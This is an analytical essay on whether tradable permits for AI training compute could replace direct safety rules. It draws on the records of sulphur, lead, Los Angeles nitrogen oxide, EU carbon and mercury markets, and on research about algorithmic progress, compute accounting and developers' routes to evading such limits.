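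Firms didn't make most of these savings at first. Carlson and colleagues calculate that actual costs were $280 million above the minimum in 1995 and $339 million above it in 1996. Politics partly explains this. Some state regulators approved the cost of scrubbers in advance to protect local miners of high-sulphur coal, while many states made utilities wait to recover the cost of permits.

Cutting sulphur emissions became much cheaper than people had expected in 1990, mainly because low-sulphur coal got cheaper and the ways of burning it improved. Both changes would also have helped plants under a uniform limit, so Carlson and colleagues think officials were wrong to credit trading. The coal was cheaper partly because the government had deregulated railways, which lowered the cost of shipping it from Wyoming and Montana. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emissions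 reductions to railway deregulation.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, used plants' actual behaviour in 2002, when the programme was fully running, to model how 761 older coal units chose their coal and decided whether to install scrubbers. They then predicted what the same units would have done under a uniform limit with the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million that year (in 1995 dollars), roughly a quarter of the earlier forecast. They regard this as a lower bound, because the units were still using banked and purchased permits in 2002, which made the uniform limit in the comparison fairly lenient. The estimate also leaves out the value of banking.

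### Who breathes the traded ton

A ton of sulphur dioxide does more harm upwind of a large city than in an empty part of Wyoming, but under the Acid Rain Program one permit covered a ton emitted in either place. *Designing markets for pollution when damages vary across sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2010) points out that ton-for-ton trading is based on the assumption that damage doesn't depend on where the pollution comes from.

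Chan and colleagues estimated that trading increased health damage in 2002 by $2.1 billion, or 1.8% of the total, compared with a scenario in which every unit had to stay within its own allocation plus any allowances it withdrew from its bank. Sellers were more likely to be in sparsely populated areas west of the Mississippi, while buyers were in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. The study used a value of $6 million per life, so the extra damage is equivalent to around 400 deaths in one year.

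Chan and colleagues warn against concluding that trading did more harm than good by comparing this $2.1 billion with the $200 million saving, because the saving covers only 761 units and the damage covers the whole programme. For those 761 units, they found that health damage was slightly lower with trading than under a uniform limit, by $170 million. But that limit allowed the units as much pollution as they actually emitted, including pollution covered by permits bought from cleaner plants elsewhere, so the comparison leaves out much of the effect of moving pollution from west to east.

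Before the programme started, critics worried more specifically that permits would pile up in a few places and create dangerous local concentrations of pollution, or "hot spots". Schmalensee and Stavins say that no significant hot spots appeared. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' result, because a small increase in pollution across a densely populated region can do a lot of damage without creating a hot spot in any one town. A regulator could reduce this damage by requiring more permits per ton where emissions do more harm.

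Local concentration of danger is probably the most important objection to trading compute credits as well, because a sale from Birch to the less secure Alder would move danger in the same way. The sulphur results suggest that such a shift can be harmful even when the market appears to work well, and that the regulator might not notice for years, since economists didn't measure the sulphur shift until long after 2002.

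### The direct rules behind the sulphur market

The Acid Rain Program worked alongside direct limits on sulphur. Federal standards already limited plants built after 1970 to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, and effectively made plants built from the late 1970s install scrubbers. In 2002 the 237 coal units under these standards emitted 0.56 pounds on average, compared with 1.51 pounds for the 761 older units. States also set limits for older plants to protect local air quality, which plants couldn't exceed by buying permits. These limits may be one reason hot spots didn't appear.

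The market met its target but later collapsed. By the early 2000s, scientists had learned that fine particles from sulphur dioxide were far more harmful to people than they had realised in 1990. Schmalensee and Stavins estimated the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of those benefits came from better health, although the programme was meant to protect forests and lakes. These findings strongly supported a tighter cap, but the statute gave the EPA no power to change the cap.

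President George W. Bush proposed a law to tighten the cap, but it died in committee in 2005. The EPA then tried to get the same result by regulation, requiring plants in many eastern states to surrender two extra permits for every ton they emitted. Permit prices rose above $1,200. North Carolina and others sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from interfering with air quality in other states, and that unlimited trading across state lines could not guarantee this. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2008, and the permit price fell from $315 to $115 in a day.

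The replacement rule of 2011 gave each state its own cap and allowed little trading between states. Plants had to meet these limits whether or not they held federal permits, so the permits became almost worthless, selling for $0.56 at the 2012 auction. Emissions kept falling, and had already reached 5.1 million tons by 2010, far below the original cap.

The trading itself worked as Congress designed it, but Congress had fixed the cap in law, and neither Congress nor the EPA managed to update it when the science changed. A compute cap could easily have the same problem, and AI changes much faster than the science of air pollution. The regulator would therefore need clear authority to tighten the cap, but that authority would make developers less sure what their permits were worth and less willing to plan around the market.

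### Nitrogen oxides in Los Angeles

RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market, provides the most direct comparison between trading and ordinary regulation. It began in 1994, and the regional air regulator allocated permits based on each facility's past activity and the pollution controls that already applied to it.

In *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2012) compared RECLAIM facilities with similar California facilities that remained under conventional rules and were also in areas that failed air-quality standards. Emissions at the RECLAIM facilities fell by an average of 20% relative to the matched facilities (about 24% in a 2009 draft). Changes in emissions did not vary significantly with neighbourhood demographics, which is evidence against the concern that trading would push pollution into poor or minority areas.

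This is good evidence that a permit market can outperform direct rules on the same pollutant. But matching can't rule out hidden differences between facilities, and conventional rules in the comparison areas may have been less strict. The study also measured emissions at each facility rather than where the pollution drifted, so the demographic result doesn't show that everyone's air improved equally.

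The average also doesn't show the crisis of 2000, when total emissions exceeded the cap. In RECLAIM's early years the regulator had issued more permits than firms needed, so permits were cheap and many facilities put off installing controls. By 2000 the cap had tightened. That summer California ran short of electricity, and old gas plants around Los Angeles ran far more than usual. Permit prices rose more than tenfold. Firms couldn't install equipment in a few weeks, and they had no saved permits because RECLAIM didn't allow banking. In 2001 the regulator took the large power producers out of the ordinary market and ordered them to install controls.

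The electricity crisis was partly to blame for the price spike, and some power companies seem to have exploited it. But the market's design was also at fault. Permits had been cheap in the early years, so firms had little reason to prepare, and because permits expired after a year, firms couldn't save them for a bad year. In the Acid Rain Program, where firms could bank permits, prices were stable for a decade.

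In a compute market, banking credits would protect developers from sudden shortages but also let them stockpile for one huge training run. If the regulator bans banking, it should expect occasional price spikes and demands from developers for exemptions during those spikes. A company in the middle of an expensive training run would have a strong case to make to politicians.

RECLAIM survived the crisis, and the power producers later rejoined it. In 2017 the regulator decided to phase out the market and return facilities to individual equipment standards. A state law passed that year set a deadline for many large industrial sites to install modern controls. By then critics complained that cheap surplus permits had let refineries avoid controls that other firms had installed long before. A tighter cap could have addressed most of that complaint, so the return to direct standards was partly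 a political judgement that people living near a refinery deserved controls on that refinery.

### Carbon dioxide in Europe

Carbon dioxide suits trading best because it spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. The EU Emissions Trading System covers power generation, heavy industry and, more recently, shipping.

When the EU's emissions trading system began, governments had poor data on emissions and gave firms more permits than they needed for 2005–07. When this became clear the price collapsed, and by 2007 permits were almost worthless. After 2008 the recession reduced industrial output and left another large surplus, which kept prices low for years. The EU responded by delaying auctions, and since 2019 it has automatically moved surplus permits into a reserve. Both surpluses arose because the cap was poorly set, not because trading failed.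 But a market depends on its cap, and firms always have a reason to lobby for a loose one. A regulator capping compute in a fast-growing industry would also have to guess how much developers would use without the cap.

Emissions under the EU's trading system fell by 1.3% in 2025 and have halved since 2005, according to a European Commission release carried by Marine Link, *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). The Commission says the system is on track for a 62% cut by 2030. The pace varies widely from year to year. Power-sector emissions fell by nearly 11% in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands*, but by only 0.4% in 2025.

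The market did not cause the whole halving. The Brussels Times attributes part of the 2024 fall to wind and solar power, which many European governments have subsidised heavily or set targets for. To measure the effect of carbon pricing itself, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes around the world. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%. The range falls to between 4% and 15% after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often.

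*Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (Green, 2021) reviewed 37 studies and found smaller effects. Pricing generally reduced emissions by 0% to 2% a year, and carbon taxes did better than trading. The range for the EU system was 0% to 1.5% a year. Halving emissions over twenty years takes a cut of about 3.4% a year, so even the top of that range would explain less than half of the fall. But the evidence comes mostly from years when permits were in surplus and prices were low, and the market has probably had more effect since the reforms. The two reviews conflict less than they appear to, since a cut of 1% a year for ten years adds up to nearly 10%.

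Neither review settles whether pricing can replace direct rules, because the studies mostly estimate how much a carbon price reduces emissions compared with no carbon price.

EU law lets emissions trading replace one kind of direct rule, the limit on a plant's carbon dioxide. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, a regulator that licenses a plant in the trading system may not set a separate carbon dioxide limit unless one is necessary to prevent significant local pollution. The plant must still meet direct limits on sulphur dioxide, dust and other pollutants that harm people nearby.

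### Mercury

Coal-fired power plants emit mercury, which damages the developing brain. Some of it travels around the world, but some falls close to the plant and builds up in fish. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers hazardous pollutants like mercury, requires strict standards for each source.

In 2005 the EPA took power plants off the section 112 list and created a trading programme for mercury under a more flexible part of the Clean Air Act. Morales, in a law-review comment on the case that followed, notes that the EPA had found regulation under section 112 "appropriate and necessary" only five years earlier. The programme would have capped emissions at 38 tons a year from 2010 and at 15 tons from 2018. Congressional Research Service (2008) also gives the 15-ton figure.

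In February 2008 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that later ruled on sulphur, unanimously struck down both the delisting and the trading programme before any trading began. As Morales explains, it did so because the EPA had skipped the steps that section 112 requires for taking a source off the list. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *The D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Mercury Rules* (2008) that each generating unit would have to meet strict standards, with no trading, unless the ruling was reversed or the EPA delisted the plants properly.

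The EPA issued those standards in 2011. They explicitly do not allow trading, as Schmalensee and Stavins note. Mercury emissions from US power plants have since fallen well below 15 tons a year. Cheap natural gas and the closure of many coal plants account for some of that decline, so it doesn't show how well the standards worked on their own either.

No one ever traded a mercury permit, so the mercury case can't show that trading fails for toxic substances, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It is evidence of what American law allows and what Congress wanted. In section 112, Congress decided that people who live near a source of hazardous pollution should get protection from that source. Those people might reasonably not care that the national total was falling.

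### What decided between trading and direct rules

| Pollutant | Does it matter who emits it? | Direct rules on the same pollutant | Why trading ended or shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Hardly | Unleaded fuel for new cars, later a ban | Planned end as the limit neared zero |
| Sulphur dioxide | Yes, somewhat | Standards for newer plants, state limits | Fixed cap, court ruling, state caps |
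| Nitrogen oxides in Los Angeles | Yes, somewhat | Standards for power plants after 2001, later for other facilities | Price spike, then a political decision |
| Carbon dioxide in the EU | No | Normally none at the plant | Still running |
| Mercury | Yes, for the part that falls nearby | Standards for each plant | Court ruling before it opened |

Carbon dioxide is the only one of the five for which trading has largely replaced direct limits on the pollutant at each plant and kept that role. It is also the only one that mixes evenly in the atmosphere, so the common reading is right on that point. Even for carbon dioxide, subsidies and targets for renewable energy produced much of the reduction in emissions.

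Toxicity is a poor guide to whether a pollutant is suitable for trading. Lead is about as toxic as mercury, yet refiners traded lead credits for five years, and the EPA was right to let them. Cars emitted the lead all over the country, so it made almost no difference to any child which refinery had used slightly more of it. Suitability for trading seems to depend on whether a unit does the same harm whoever uses it.

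The legal defeats are harder to classify. The mercury ruling was about procedure, so it isn't evidence for or against markets. The sulphur ruling, however, rested on a provision that exists because pollution from one state makes people ill in the next. A market with one national price couldn't guarantee protection for any particular state, and this limitation of trading would have existed without the lawsuit.

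Five programmes is a small sample, and they are not independent. Four are American, and three of those operated under the Clean Air Act, which distinguishes pollutants that need individual standards from those that don't. The pattern could partly reflect how Congress wrote that law in 1970 and 1990.

The successes of emissions trading are still evidence against the view that markets can't regulate anything dangerous. RECLAIM seems to have cut pollution more than conventional rules did, and sulphur trading saved at least $200 million in a year. But in each case the permits replaced a limit on the same substance that firms were trading. A refinery that bought lead credits still had to meet fire-safety rules, and nobody proposed that the credits should excuse it from an inspection. Replacing a security audit with a compute permit would mean using a permit for one thing to waive a safety requirement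 on another, which none of the five programmes tried.

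## Whether a limit on training compute limits danger

A cap on sulphur dioxide limits harm fairly directly because the gas harms the people who breathe it. Computing power leads to harm only indirectly. Developers use it to make models more capable, and a capable enough model may cause harm, depending on who uses it and how. A cap on training compute therefore limits danger only if more compute reliably brings more capability, and more capability reliably brings more hazard (a higher probability of serious harm from a training run or the model it produces).

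### Compute and capability

The link between compute and capability is strongest among the most advanced models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start.

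The link is much weaker for smaller models. The minimum compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Efficiency also varies widely within a single company. After Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile still turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

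For safety, evidence on how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score probably matters more than evidence on who leads. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not it is the best model available. If the compute needed to train such a model keeps falling, a cap that once prevented developers from training one will eventually fail to do so.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

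Researchers call this fall in the compute needed for a given capability algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, a cap of C units has the same effect after t years as a cap of

C × g^t

units would have had at the start. With threefold improvement, the cap doubles in effect every 7.6 months and is 27 times as loose after three years. To keep a cap of 5,000 permits equally strict, the regulator would have to cut it to 1,667 permits after one year, 556 after two and 185 after three. European carbon emissions, by comparison, took about twenty years to halve.

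| Yearly improvement | Time for the cap to double in effect | Looseness after three years | Permits needed to stay equally strict, from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 8× | 625 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 27× | 185 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× | 5 |
| 50× | 2.1 months | 125,000× | fewer than 1 |

Threefold is a cautious assumption. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts efficiency gains at about threefold, judging from the falling price of running open models. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for developers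 who reach a level of capability that someone else has already reached. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI.)

These estimates are weak evidence for any particular number, because developers rarely publish their training compute and models get near-perfect scores on most tests within a couple of years. Epoch AI also points out that some estimates assume every lab's methods are equally good at any given time, and that estimated progress could be up to nine times slower without this assumption. But different ways of estimating the yearly gain mostly put it at several-fold, and even a twofold gain each year would make a fixed cap eight times looser in three years.

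A regulator can respond by revising the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a standing panel of experts to advise on revisions and powers to act quickly on its advice. But if efficiency triples every year, the regulator would have to cut permits by two thirds annually, far more than is usual in other permit markets, and developers would lobby hard against it. A permit saved for three years would also allow 27 times as much effective compute as when it was issued. If the regulator allows banking at all, saved permits should probably lose value over time.

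The permit market would also encourage research that weakens the cap. Pollution permits reward firms for finding cheaper ways to cut emissions, which does no harm because a power plant that burns less coal emits less sulphur. Compute permits reward developers for training the same model with less compute, since they can sell the permits they save, but the model is just as dangerous. In the earlier example, Birch had 500 permits to spare because it had found a more efficient way to train. After the sale, Birch still has its model, and Alder can train a bigger one. Developers gain more from this kind of research as the permit price rises.

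### What the cap would still slow

A fixed cap could still slow AI progress a lot. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) into three factors. Each year, chips provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, developers spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. The cap stops growth from the first two factors but not the third, so a tenfold gain in effective compute would take about 25 months instead of 11.

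*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supports a similar conclusion using a different method. It combines many tests into one scale, on which the best models gained 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, they would still have gained about 0.3 points a year (the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5). A 0.55-point gain would then take about 22 months instead of 12. Ten extra months for each such gain could be very valuable to people working on safeguards, but the delay wouldn't stop models from becoming dangerous.

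The delay would be longer if new methods mainly help very large runs. In experiments described in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), transformers, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few good ideas at larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while developers have the training compute to exploit them. In that case, capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing.

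I would be wrong to lean on this too heavily.

The experiments used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, about a hundred million times smaller than today's largest. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers under a lasting limit might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do.

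Permits for training runs would also not restrict most AI research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if a government delays only the training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods. He calls the result a "software overhang". Progress would jump when the delayed runs went ahead, and other countries could steal the unused methods before then.

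AI systems that do AI research could speed up software progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems take over research tasks fast enough and also become efficient enough at those tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The compute in the model is used to run the AI researchers, so a cap on training would not limit it. The result shows why a regulator can't assume that software will keep improving at its past rate. It doesn't show that a cap would fail, because the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training or experimental compute would stop the loop.

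### More capability from a smaller run

In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 but had probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems after its initial training on text. Most developers had previously used about 100 times more compute for the initial training than for everything afterwards. New methods made the later training improve models so much that a developer could cut the initial training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of initial training and $2 million of later training performs as well as one that had previously needed $200 million and $2 million.

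A limit set just below GPT-4.5's training compute would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, which was more capable on many useful tasks. Even counting reinforcement learning, as California's law does, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out after the period Mertens and colleagues studied, so their finding that compute matters most at the frontier may partly reflect an earlier way of building models.

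Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary, because OpenAI had been in a hurry and had not yet learned to use the new methods on its biggest models, and because developers could not keep expanding post-training so quickly for much more than a year. Total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, so the episode is poor evidence that compute has stopped mattering. It is good evidence, though, that the relationship between compute and capability can change within months, faster than most regulators revise their rules.

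Developers can also spend more compute when people use a model, letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does more work when it runs. With permits of 10^24 FLOP each, the developer would need one permit instead of 100. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari notes that the main compute thresholds, including the EU's, exclude compute spent on running a model.

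A regulator could try to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms as a rough measure of capability:

capability ≈ a log(T) + b log(I),

where T is training compute, I is compute spent on using the model, and a and b are weights. This is awkward for a permit market, which needs to add up units. Suppose the weights are equal, and a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^15 FLOP for each answer. Raising either figure by 10% adds the same capability, but the first increase takes 10^25 FLOP and the second takes 10^14 per answer. The regulator couldn't set one exchange rate that stayed right as models and uses changed. A scheme that covered every use of a model would also apply to millions of harmless conversations.

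Developers can also get around a limit on training through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. The regulator would have to decide whether the smaller model also needs permits for the original's training. If it doesn't, developers can produce capable models with very few permits once one strong model exists. If it does, a lab that distills its own model into ten smaller ones has to buy permits for the same training run eleven times. Epoch AI also reports that frontier capabilities tend to reach models that run on a personal computer in less than a year, so a cap may do more to delay dangerous capabilities than to limit how many people eventually have them.

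### Capability and hazard

Two equally capable models can carry very different risks, as with Alder and Birch, whose security differs, but a compute cap treats them alike if they used the same amount of compute. A cap can also miss dangerous models that need little compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for regulating compute, accepts that narrow models, such as some for military use, can pose major risks at small scale.

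A yearly cap also does nothing about models that already exist. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even if the developer deletes the model, other countries can't verify that no copies remain. The stock of dangerous models can keep growing even though permits limit new training each year.

Barnett gives two conditions for a limit on training to work. Training advanced models must require large clusters of chips that a government can monitor, and any model developers can train below the limit must be safe. The second condition is especially hard to meet in a permit market, because permits let developers train large models if they pay.

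### How a trade can raise the danger

Trading can increase danger even if total compute never changes. Suppose that hazard rises with the square of a run's size, and that a run of 100 units has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. (These numbers are invented.) The hazard of a run of x units is then

h(x) = 0.10 × (x/100)²,

which gives 0.1% for a run of 10 units. If ten developers each do a run of 10 units, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^10, or about 1%. Now nine of them sell their permits to the tenth, which does one run of 100 units. The hazard is 10%. Everyone has obeyed the cap, every seller has made money, and the danger has risen tenfold.

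Developers would have good reason to make this trade. If the most capable model wins most of the customers, the last few permits needed for a record-breaking run are worth more to its developer than to a firm with a small model.

Combining small runs into one large run lowers the total risk if hazard rises more slowly than run size. For example, if hazard rises with the square root of run size and a run of 100 units carries a 10% risk, a run of 10 units carries about 3.2%. Ten of these smaller runs carry about 27% between them, compared with 10% for the single large run. If hazard is exactly proportional to run size, trading credits makes almost no difference to the total risk.

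Nobody knows how hazard grows with training compute. Test scores offer a rough starting point. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the odds of a correct answer rise with roughly the 0.34th power of compute. If hazard did the same, a fixed amount of compute would be safer used for a few large runs than for many small ones. But causing a catastrophe is harder than answering a question. If an attack needs six separate successes, each unlikely and each rising with the 0.34th power of compute, the chance of all six rises with about the square of compute. Hazard may well rise steeply for difficult, many-step attacks and slowly for simple misuse.

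The comparison also assumes that all ten developers are equally careful. The ten small runs would be as dangerous as the large one if each had a hazard of about 1.05%, roughly ten times the figure in the example. That is possible if small developers have much weaker security, and each extra developer gives thieves another target. But if all ten models share the same flaw, their risks overlap and the total is below 1%.

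### A limit on each run

The obvious remedy is to limit the size of each run as well as the total. If total compute is X and no run may exceed L, the highest combined hazard in the example is about

0.10 × XL/100².

With 100 permits and a limit of 20 units per run, developers can do five full-sized runs with a combined hazard of 2%. Lowering the limit to 10 units reduces the hazard to 1%. Without a run limit, the regulator would have to cut the industry's total compute from 100 units to about 32 to achieve the same reduction. A run limit can therefore be much cheaper for developers than a tight cap if hazard rises steeply with run size.

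But a run limit is itself a direct safety requirement. If a permit market is safe only with a run limit, it supplements direct rules rather than replacing them.

A regulator could stay closer to a pure market by requiring more permits per unit for larger runs. Suppose a run of x units needs x²/10 permits. A run of 10 needs 10 permits, as before, but a run of 100 needs 1,000. With 100 permits in total, the largest possible run is about 32 units, and the combined hazard stays near 1% however developers trade. This works well if the regulator knows how hazard changes across the whole range of run sizes. A run limit requires less knowledge, because the regulator only has to decide which size is too dangerous. The rising permit requirement also gives developers a strong reason to pretend that one run is several. A run of 30 units would need 90 permits, while three runs of 10 would need only 30.

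Both remedies weaken as algorithms improve. If hazard depends on effective compute and algorithms become three times as efficient by next year, a run of 10 units then will be as dangerous as a run of 30 today. Its hazard will be 0.9%, and ten such runs will have a combined hazard of about 8.6%, which is most of the danger the limit was meant to prevent. If hazard instead rises with the square root of size, a limit of 10 units increases the danger from the start, because it replaces one run that has a 10% hazard with ten runs that have a combined hazard of 27%.

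### Counting compute

To estimate the compute for a language model's initial training, Mertens and colleagues use the standard formula

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens would need about 2×10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict, because the developer doesn't know in advance how much the model will have to write while it practises.

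Existing tools can partly verify how much compute a training run used after it ends. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor and control chips. Cloud companies' usage logs miss chips that a developer owns itself. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing job, but not whether it is AI training or something else, such as a climate simulation.

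A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would be better. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and four more years to deploy it widely. Nvidia's H100 chips have counters that track operations, but they are meant for debugging, and a cheater could probably alter the readings. According to Ansari, the EU, the UK and the US all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report as of April 2026.

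In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Developers would regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research, customers and other uses, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland presents this as a first step towards pacing, or deliberately delaying when developers build AI systems of a given capability. He argues that nearly every pacing policy needs such checks because a developer could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

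*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a method for tracking and reporting how a company uses its compute. The company logs the chip type, hours used and time of every job. For a research job, the log also records its owner, its code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents it started. For a job that runs a finished model, the log records which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output feeds back into training. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as unrelated to capabilities. An auditor verifies the report.

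Adding up the hours means converting different chips into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. But the right ratio depends on the job, since running a model relies heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, as well as on raw calculation. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer would prefer whichever ratio made its own chips count for less, so the regulator would have to fix the ratios in advance and update them for each new chip.

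Telling capability research from other work is harder. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs. In their example of a company that isn't pacing, capability research uses 64% of compute, serving customers uses 19% and other research uses 4%. They admit that many cases are borderline. For instance, someone who studies why a model makes mistakes may learn how to make it both safer and more capable. A market that covered only final training runs would avoid some of these decisions, but someone would still have to separate final runs from experiments.

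Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. This estimate deserves some caution because they are proposing the system themselves.

An error of 6% would be tolerable for a cap on the industry's total compute, because algorithms that improve threefold a year loosen the cap by that much in under three weeks. The same error would be more serious for a limit on single runs. If a company had chips equal to one million H100s and hid 6% of them for three months, those 60,000 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could perform about 2×10^26 operations, twice the threshold in the California and New York laws. If a rule allowed a company to use only 20% of its compute for capability research, hiding another 6% of its total would let it do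 nearly a third more of that research.

### Evasion

A developer can try to avoid a compute limit by splitting a large job so that each part looks small, spreading the work over several providers, labelling it as something else, or building on a model that someone has already trained. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist examine how cloud companies could spot split or altered jobs, and they are fairly optimistic. Detection would be harder if the parts ran in different companies' data centres, because no single provider would see them all.

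Clear accounting rules would close some loopholes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, argues that vague rules about what to count create loopholes, and that badly designed rules can also discourage developers from reducing risks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capability research.

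Evasion will probably get easier with time. Barnett expects that better methods for training across scattered clusters could let developers build dangerous models on chips that nobody monitors. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would increasingly intrude on privacy and burden ordinary users. As algorithms improve, the cluster size needed to train a dangerous model will keep falling.

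### The case for compute anyway

Compute still has advantages that no other measure of AI development has. Sastry and colleagues point out that large training runs are easy to detect, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can keep chips away from particular users, which is far harder with data or algorithms because anyone can copy them. A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, so governments can track new chips from the manufacturer. Inspectors can also measure compute more objectively than danger.

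The biggest advantage of a compute limit may be its timing. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so a regulator can stop a run before there is a finished model to steal or leak. Barnett argues that preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing the model afterwards. He also thinks that governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months, because algorithmic progress would otherwise undermine the limit.

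These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models deserve attention, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. A threshold can be useful for this even if it is fairly inaccurate. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer runs some unnecessary tests and the regulator learns that the model is harmless. A permit market on its own doesn't include testing, so any error from using compute as a measure of danger goes uncorrected.

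## What a higher price of compute does to safety spending

A binding cap makes compute more expensive, because developers have to pay for permits as well as chips and electricity. Even a free permit adds to the cost, because a developer who uses it gives up the money from selling it. Developers will therefore use less compute. The cut could come out of capability work, as supporters of a cap might hope, or out of safety work, which needs compute for testing models and for training them to refuse dangerous requests.

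### A race in which safety and performance compete for compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice. Rival developers buy compute at a price r and split it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A developer's performance is

p = B × X_p^β,

where X_p is the compute it uses for performance, B is its productivity, and β is how fast performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. Its safety is

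s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ),

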